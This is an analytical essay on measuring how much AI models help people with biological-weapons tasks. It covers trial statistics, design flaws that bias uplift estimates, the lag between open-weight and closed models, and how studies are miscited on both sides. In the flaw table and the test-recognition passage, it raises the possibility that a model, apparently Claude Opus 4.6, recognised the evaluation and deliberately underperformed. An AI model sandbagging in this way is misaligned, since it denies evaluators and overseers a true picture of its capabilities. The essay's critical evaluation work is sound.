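### "Not significant" and "no effect"

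In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warned medical researchers that misreading non-significant results was a far greater problem than overrating significant ones. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* later examined articles from ten journals and estimated that 81% of those discussing a non-significant result may have treated it as showing no effect.

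The calculation of a P value starts by assuming that there is no effect, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains. The P value of 0.759 for the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial therefore does not mean there was a 76% chance that the models did not help. When Hong and colleagues did estimate a probability, using a Bayesian model that drew on all five tasks, they got a 78% chance that AI had increased completion of the core tasks.

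A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. In the trial, people with models completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as people without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The control group's completion rate was 6.6%, so the interval corresponds to a rate between 1.6% and 17% for people with models. Forecasters had expected a rise from 12% to 27%, a ratio of 2.25. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial could not rule out a proportional gain of that size.

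The Bayesian estimate for a typical task was 1.4 times (range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the true effect was above 1. This estimate uses the data more fully than five separate tests, but it assumes that results on one task are informative about the others. For a safety decision, the upper end of either interval matters more than the middle, because a claim that a model adds little is well supported only when the upper end is below the level that would cause concern.

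### Which way each flaw pushes the result

Adding participants makes an uplift estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct a design that measures the wrong thing. The table shows common design flaws, whether each usually raises or lowers measured uplift, and which details in a published study reveal it.

| Flaw | Usual effect on measured uplift | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Task too hard for nearly everyone | Understates | Success near zero in both groups |
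| Participants lack an attacker's motive, time or skill | Usually understates | Pay, hours allowed, dropouts and backgrounds |
| Safeguards left on | Understates what an altered open-weight model adds | Refusals, and how researchers scored them |
| Weak elicitation | Understates | Basic tools or prompts, with no attempt to improve them |
| Untrained users | Understates | Little training, or a model that does better alone |
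| AI answers in the control group's search results | Understates | No mention of blocking or logging AI use |
| A model that recognises the test and holds back | Understates | A new model doing worse than its predecessor |
| Plans scored by rubric and never carried out | Usually overstates | Longer answers scoring higher |
| Tasks that favour the model | Overstates | Hints or obstacles that suit a chatbot |
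| No internet-only group | Overstates, if readers credit the model with every success | No figure for people without AI |

When very few people succeed at a task, a trial can miss a small benefit from AI, which is called a floor effect. If a model raised success from 1% to 3%, Hong and colleagues' trial would have produced about one success without AI and two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. The Los Alamos study had the opposite problem, because its control group found the task fairly easy. Its researchers recommend tasks that few or no people can complete without AI, which is risky because people with AI may fail too. Their better suggestion is to split the work into segments and let everyone attempt each one, including people who failed the one before. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a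 virus, so fewer people attempted the later task.

**Motive, time and skill.** Paskov and colleagues note that researchers cannot recruit real attackers and must use students or professionals. Hong and colleagues' participants had 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the subject at home. More time would probably have helped participants both with and without AI, so its effect on the gap between them is uncertain, though people with a new tool usually have more to learn. Experts need a model less than beginners do, but they are better at noticing its mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI seems to help trained scientists more than it helped the beginners in their study.

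A trial also fixes the route that participants take, whereas an attacker can choose. Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages of a biological attack can be completed in several ways, so the chance of getting through such a stage is

P(stage) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

with one p for each route. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give 27% between them. A trial of one route could find no uplift while the model helped a great deal with another.

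**Safeguards.** Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety classifiers, but switching off a classifier does not undo refusal training. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models did alone on a long virology exercise and scored every refusal as zero, so a low score could reflect refusal, inability or both. An attacker using an open-weight model altered not to refuse would be limited only by what the model is unable to do.

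**Elicitation and training.** On most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, models scored higher alone than when people used them, which suggests that the users limited the scores. An exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which beginners using models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Most of the specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in tests of a model's maximum capability should be trained in using AI or already familiar with it. Some also warned that people may follow the model when they should not.

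Null results can also come from the models' mistakes, not only the users'. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Better prompting might have avoided some of these errors, but if a model doesn't know the answer, a finding of little uplift is accurate.

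Control participants who use AI can hide part of the effect a study is trying to measure. Four of the 76 control participants in Hong and colleagues' study admitted to using AI occasionally. If nobody else did, this could have hidden at most about 5% of the effect, and excluding the four changed no conclusion. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search tab without AI summaries, but could not rule out that participants used chatbots elsewhere. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested giving participants locked-down laptops and letting them admit to cheating at the end without losing their pay.

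**Test recognition.** In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 multiplied the score of written protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial and underperformed. They also note that the trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the whole pattern could be noise. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

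### The case that trials exaggerate uplift

People who think models have added little can, in turn, object to studies that found large gains on the grounds that fluent text scores well on rubrics and models are very good at producing it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer and more often set out as numbered steps, but slightly less clear. Length could not raise scores on most of their tests, which had fixed right answers, but it could in a trial of written plans, where a grader judges how complete and convincing a plan looks.

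Researchers can also choose tasks that suit the model. To make uplift easier to detect, the Los Alamos researchers propose giving participants mislabelled samples or incomplete materials, which would create problems that are hard to diagnose without AI. But a trial made up of problems chosen because a chatbot can solve them would overstate how much it helps with ordinary work. Participants also know whether they have AI, and those who expect it to help may try harder.

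A trial that supplies a laboratory can overstate how many percentage points a model adds to real attackers' chances of success. Suppose a model raises success in the trial from 10% to 20%, but real attackers would get the equipment and materials only half the time, with or without AI. Their chances would then rise from 5% to 10%. The model would still double the success rate, but the uplift would be five percentage points instead of ten.

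Small trials tend to overstate uplift when they detect it. With ten people in each group, the smallest gap that is statistically significant under Fisher's exact test is 50 percentage points. If the true uplift is 30 points, any trial that detects it will report at least 50. If only the striking results are published, the published record will overstate the uplift too.

These complaints apply mainly to the written trials, while floor effects and limited training apply mainly to the laboratory ones. These flaws probably explain some of the gap between the large gains in written trials and the small gains in laboratory trials. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because scores on tests with fixed answers are hard to inflate and laboratory assay results are hard to dispute.

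### From closed models to open ones

Nearly all of the best trials used closed models, so their value for this debate depends on what they imply about open ones. A closed-model trial puts an upper limit on an open-weight model's uplift if the closed model was at least as good at the task, its safeguards were off, and nobody has retrained the open-weight model to perform better. That limit is the upper end of the trial's interval. For Hong and colleagues' core tasks, it is 2.6 times the control group's success rate, so even if the two models were equally capable, the trial would not support a claim that the open-weight model gives no uplift.

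Such a ceiling lasts only until open-weight models overtake the closed ones in the trial:

useful life after publication = lag − time from the closed model's release to publication

AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models in hacking by six to ten months for most of 2025. Hong and colleagues' trial began in late June 2025. If the lag were similar in biology, open-weight models would have matched the models available at the trial's start sometime between December 2025 and April 2026. The trial's results were published in February 2026, so they may have stopped being an upper limit for open-weight models anywhere from two months before publication to two months after.

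Open-weight models have very probably caught up by now with the closed models that participants used. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anterola and colleagues list scores of about 35% for Claude Opus 4, which participants had from the first day, and about 41% for GPT-5, which they had for the last weeks. Reflection measured 52% for Beam and 56.4% for GLM-5.2, both open-weight models, although it may have run the test differently. Those scores match or exceed the 52% that Anterola and colleagues list for GPT-5.5, a closed model from April 2026. Open-weight models could therefore lag behind closed ones by less time in biology than in hacking, at least on this test.

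*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small comparison in which a working scientist gave several models a question about preparing clinical samples and an expert colleague graded the answers. The open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each scored 85% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, while Opus 5.5 refused to answer. But the two open-weight models were on their maximum effort setting and Opus 5 was not. At the same setting as Opus 5, Kimi K3 also scored 75%. A comparison with one question and one grader cannot establish a ranking of the models.

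A positive result is more useful than a null one because it gives defenders a few months to prepare before open-weight models reach the same capability. A null result can go out of date quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025 and could choose the right pieces of DNA, which the older models had failed to do.

Users also become more skilled over time. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguished how well people can use a model today from how well they will use it after several years of practice. Most trials measure the first. The second matters more for an open-weight model, because copies stay available while people learn and build better tools around them.

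The baseline also changes as new tools become available, which can hide a long series of small gains. OpenAI's definition of high biological risk avoids this by measuring help against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline makes results comparable over time, but it cannot isolate what one more release adds.

In a post published by METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the Hong trial reports that four new frontier models launched while it was running. The researcher proposes running large trials about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between, but accepts that this would not be enough for irreversible releases, which include every open-weight model.

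### A trial both sides could accept

A fair trial would need to address the objections that studies understate uplift and that they overstate it. An independent laboratory could run a biology trial with harmless materials before the developer publishes the weights. The laboratory would keep the altered model on its own locked machines.

| Part of the trial | Specification |
|---|---|
| Groups | Internet only, with AI blocked; internet and an older open-weight model; internet and the new model; internet and a closed service with its safeguards on |
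| Models | Both open-weight models with refusals removed and good tools; fixed versions throughout |
| Participants | Beginners, assigned at random, with 300 in each group |
| Training | Practice with AI for everyone, until they pass a test on an unrelated task |
| Task | Several segments and more than one permitted route; piloted until about 20% of people succeed without AI |
| Main outcome | A physical result, checked by staff who do not know the groups |
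| Main comparison | The new model against the internet alone |
| Published results | Success in each group with confidence intervals, progress by segment, refusals and admitted cheating |

Open-weight models have one practical advantage in these studies, because their developers cannot change them partway through. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who had seen a closed model start refusing more requests during preparations for a study, with no way to get the earlier version back.

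Both sides would have to agree in advance on how much uplift matters. If they chose ten percentage points, they could accept that the model adds little if the upper end of the 95% interval is below ten, and that it adds something real if the lower end is above zero. A small gain could meet both conditions. With 300 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of meeting the first condition if the model had no effect, and nearly the same chance of meeting the second if the model raised the success rate from 20% to 30%. A limit of five points would require about four times as many people.

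Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people. At the same cost per person, a trial of 1,200 people would cost about $15 million. That estimate is probably too high for a trial of the same length, since the METR post says most of the costs are fixed. The post also raises the possibility of a trial that keeps recruiting as new models appear. This would shorten the wait before each release, provided the laboratory also kept adding people to the internet-only group.

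Experts would need a separate study. They are harder to recruit, and their success at original research is harder to define, so a first study might yield only intervals and detailed observations rather than a clear conclusion. Before either study begins, prominent people on both sides should publish the results they expect and the result that would change their minds. If the interval for beginners runs from below zero to above ten points, the laboratory should report the trial as inconclusive and recruit more people.

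## How the same studies are cited for opposite conclusions

Since 2023, both critics and defenders of open-weight models have cited biology studies for conclusions that the studies could not support. Sometimes the researchers drew such conclusions themselves.

### A policy paper and its sources

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to publish, partly because they could help people make biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked every source the paper cited on biological risk. 1a3orn asked whether a model could provide information that people could not easily find elsewhere, and whether a lack of such information was what stopped people from making these weapons. 1a3orn concluded that none of the sources provided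 good evidence for the paper's case.

Several citations led back to one exercise that Soice, Esvelt and colleagues ran with students who had no graduate training in science. Three groups asked chatbots, including GPT-4 and some open models, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named possible pathogens and described ways of obtaining them. No group worked with a search engine alone, so the exercise could not show whether the chatbots made any difference. Even so, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited it for the claim that "AIs will increase the number of people who could commit acts of bioterrorism". The policy paper cited the exercise twice, and two of its other sources also cited it, so these four citations amount to only one piece of evidence.

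Other sources were more cautious than the policy paper. An overview of AI and biological misuse left open how much better language models were than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects. Anthropic came closest to providing evidence. After experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models, the company judged that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person more than the internet alone, though probably only slightly at that time. But Anthropic did not publish the data behind this judgment. 1a3orn considered it some evidence, but not a sound basis for policy.

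1a3orn also overreached at least once. OpenAI had reported that an early version of GPT-4 readily re-engineered some biochemical compounds that people could find online. Altering a known compound is a different task from looking it up, but 1a3orn took the report, if anything, as a sign that GPT-4 was no threat compared with the internet.

The hackathon study by Gopal and colleagues, which came out while 1a3orn was writing, had no internet-only group either. Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that people could find the same information elsewhere. They wrote that they were claiming only that models make it quicker and easier to understand a subject and judge whether a plan is feasible, not that the information is otherwise unattainable. 1a3orn replied that if internet search had been invented in 2020, someone could have written the same paragraph about Google. The analogy is a good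 argument against banning something just because it makes information easier to find, but it does not show that the extra ease is harmless.

### Replies to 1a3orn

One of the hackathon study's authors replied beneath the essay and conceded that a search-only group would have made the study much more rigorous. The author said the team had discussed having one but decided against it. The author also agreed that the study did not establish that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts.

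The author still defended the study's forecast about more capable models, arguing that a language model works like an inexpensive tutor and can explain things that a beginner could not get from a journal article alone. The author added that anyone confident that models will not help with biological weapons should therefore be willing to bet that they will have almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years. This is a reasonable challenge, but it applies to AI in general, because, as another reply pointed out, closed models will also answer most laboratory questions if the user words them innocently.

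Other readers found mistakes in the essay. 1a3orn had said the policy paper argued for a ban on powerful open models, but the paper states in a footnote that it does not claim existing models are already too risky. 1a3orn conceded paying too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but noted that the paper made factual claims about models that might be far in the future while recommending that governments and developers act soon.

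In the essay, 1a3orn justified the choice of policy paper by linking to four AI policy researchers and saying they had praised it as thoughtful. Readers pointed out that all four were co-authors of the paper, and one of them added that none of their comments had called it thoughtful.

1a3orn also noted that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had funded much of this research, and wondered whether it had wanted studies that would support restrictions. Someone at another organisation it funded replied that they could recall only one time it had asked for a specific piece of work. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute of a researcher whom 1a3orn cited as saying that knowledge is not the main obstacle to biological weapons. This makes deliberate bias less likely, but the lack of control groups was a flaw regardless of what the funder wanted.

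### Null results read as zero

A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a forum post about the essay, hoped for better evidence from RAND, which was writing up a comparison of teams with and without language models. RAND published its trial in January 2024, and OpenAI published its own soon after. Neither trial found a statistically significant benefit from the models, but RAND and OpenAI both acknowledged limits to what they had shown. The results were a reason to doubt that the models of 2023 helped much with planning, but they supported little beyond that.

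In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models. In the chapter *Public Safety*, NTIA wrote of tasks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks". It was comparing models with information on the internet.

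RAND and OpenAI had tested three models in total, and only on biological weapons. NTIA cited neither trial for the sentence. Its footnote instead gives a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-folding software AlphaFold. NTIA had summarized the evidence better earlier in the same chapter, when it called the comparison between open models and other sources, such as search engines, "unclear".

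NTIA cited RAND's trial five times in the chapter, sometimes for opposite sides of the argument. It cited the trial for the claim that language models can act as laboratory assistants, a risk that fine-tuning open weights might increase, and for the claim that a weapon-maker also needs expertise and equipment to produce anything physical. NTIA also inconsistently described a news story about criminals using Llama 2 to help steal login details, writing in the main text that the model "may have helped" them and in a footnote that it "has already helped" them.

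NTIA wrote that sentence in mid-2024, so "current" refers to models of that time, and it warned that future models might pose risks. Quoting the sentence now to describe today's models applies it to systems NTIA never considered. Brent and McKelvey reached the opposite conclusion even about models of that time. They tested three models from 2024, concluded that such models increase the risk, and warned that flawed assessments may create "a false sense of security". Like NTIA, they had no comparison group that used only the internet, so neither they nor NTIA had measured the difference they described.

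By 2026, NTIA's report was also being cited on the other side of the argument. Zhang and colleagues list it among 13 sources for the concern that AI may make biological harm easier for beginners, along with RAND's trial, the hackathon and the student exercise. The citations are accurate, because all of the sources discuss the concern. But a reader who did not open them could easily mistake the list for 13 findings that AI helps. RAND found no benefit, NTIA had written that there was none, and the hackathon and student exercise could not measure it.

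### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the main laboratory trial and the main trial of computer tasks. It describes the evidence of real-world uplift as "mixed", citing a study in which models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon, and earlier studies that found little or no effect.

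The summary is fair overall, but it criticises the null results more than the positive one. It faults the earlier studies for small samples, possibly unrepresentative participants and outdated models. The positive result, from Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4, probably came from a small trial too. After discussing Anthropic's trials, Zhang and colleagues complain that previous uplift studies had samples as small as eight to ten people. OpenAI's null result came from a study of 100 people. A small sample is also a reason for caution about a positive result, and the report does add, a few pages later, that larger studies are needed to confirm the gains.

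Anthropic's document is also the report's only reference for the statement that AI lets novices find and understand relevant information faster than internet searches do. It is one of three references for the statement that AI can help substantially more with weapons than the internet alone. Much of the report's case for uplift therefore depends on one company's testing, which resembles the pattern 1a3orn found in 2023. The evidence was better than in 2023, however, because Anthropic's trial had an internet-only group.

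The report also explains that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop weapons. This is a statement of uncertainty, but a critic of open release may cite it as a finding of danger, and a defender as an admission that the companies found none. The biology bullet point in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about the report, repeats the companies' concern without mentioning that the evidence was mixed.

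In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote of a "broad consensus" that future models are highly likely to give significant help to motivated users with average expertise, in areas from creating pathogens to cyberattacks. They gave no source, but the claim directly follows a sentence about the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, so readers may assume that the consensus came from there. The 2026 edition describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the overall risk, and notes that some experts still see equipment, materials and laboratory work as serious obstacles for novices. The claim by Özcan and colleagues is compatible with this because it concerns future models, but even a widely shared expectation about future models is not evidence that existing ones provide uplift.

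### One trial, several headlines

Hong and colleagues reported that in their laboratory trial, mid-2025 models did not substantially increase the number of beginners who completed complex procedures, but there were signs of a modest benefit. Someone who quotes only one of these findings can make the trial support almost any position. Each statement in the table draws on the trial's results and would mislead a reader who saw it alone.

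| Statement about the trial | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| AI did not help beginners in the laboratory | The trial could easily have missed a real benefit |
| AI made beginners 1.4 times as likely to succeed | The researchers calculated this after seeing the results, and the plausible range includes a hindrance |
| More beginners with AI reached 21 of the 22 stages | The exception was finishing the DNA task, which the main outcome required |
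| Four beginners with AI completed the core steps in making a virus | Five beginners without AI did so too |
| Open-weight models do not help beginners | The participants used closed models from 2025, and open ones have improved since |

Zhang and colleagues reported large gains on computer tasks in the same month, and quoting either trial alone gives a distorted picture. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports both the mixed laboratory evidence and the gains on computer tasks, and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That reading is sensible, but the review also repeats Zhang and colleagues' description of an odds ratio of 4.16 as a gain in accuracy.

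Headlines also obscure the difference between writing a protocol and carrying it out. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than they were with the internet alone. The result is striking and uses the right comparison, but it concerns writing instructions. The article also reports an AISI finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, which supports the headline more directly. But success with a model does not by itself show uplift, since people may also succeed without one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells.

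Comparisons between models and experts cause similar confusion. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models now exceed its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60%. The International AI Safety Report cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. These figures measure how much the models know. A writer who infers harm from them has to assume that a beginner could get that knowledge from the model, could not have found it online and could use it in a laboratory.

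Developers' reassurances can also be repeated without the baseline they refer to. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection calls its model's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Without the last five words, the statement would mean that Beam adds nothing to what a person can do with the internet. Reflection itself came close to claiming this, based on its trial, which had no internet-only group.

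### Disagreements that remain

Correcting these citations would remove some bad arguments from both sides, but several disagreements would remain. One is whether to restrict a model because of what its successors will probably be able to do. In the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, a supporter of open source conceded that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" would eventually become a losing argument, because AI is becoming useful for most things. The commenter added that paper and electric lighting are also useful for most things and nobody bans them, and wanted evidence that AI helps with weapons more than it helps with other work. Another commenter replied that the right comparison was between how much AI helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. That comparison seems better for pandemics, since a technology could speed up all of biology equally and still leave defenders too slow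 to stop an outbreak.

People also disagree about who benefits most from AI. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the real risk depends on the answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience changed how AI affected participants' success in growing cells, but 84% of participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale, so the trial cannot settle the question.

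Researchers also withhold some of their evidence. A SecureBio employee replied to 1a3orn that biosecurity researchers base their views partly on information they think would be dangerous to share, and admitted that outsiders cannot correct them if they have misread it. 1a3orn answered that anyone who uses secret evidence to argue for new laws should meet an unusually high standard, for instance by paying trusted opponents to work with them. That would help, though the public would still have to trust the people chosen. The International AI Safety Report notes that classified data and weapons treaties also limit what researchers can study or publish.

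The last disagreement is about how to weigh the possible harm against the benefits. 1a3orn pointed out that the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and argued that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh the harm from even a hundred such attacks. Critics replied that the right comparison was a pandemic, which could kill millions. Both calculations can be right, because they concern different events. Choosing between them requires an estimate of how much open models raise the chance of a pandemic, which none of the studies cited by either side provides.
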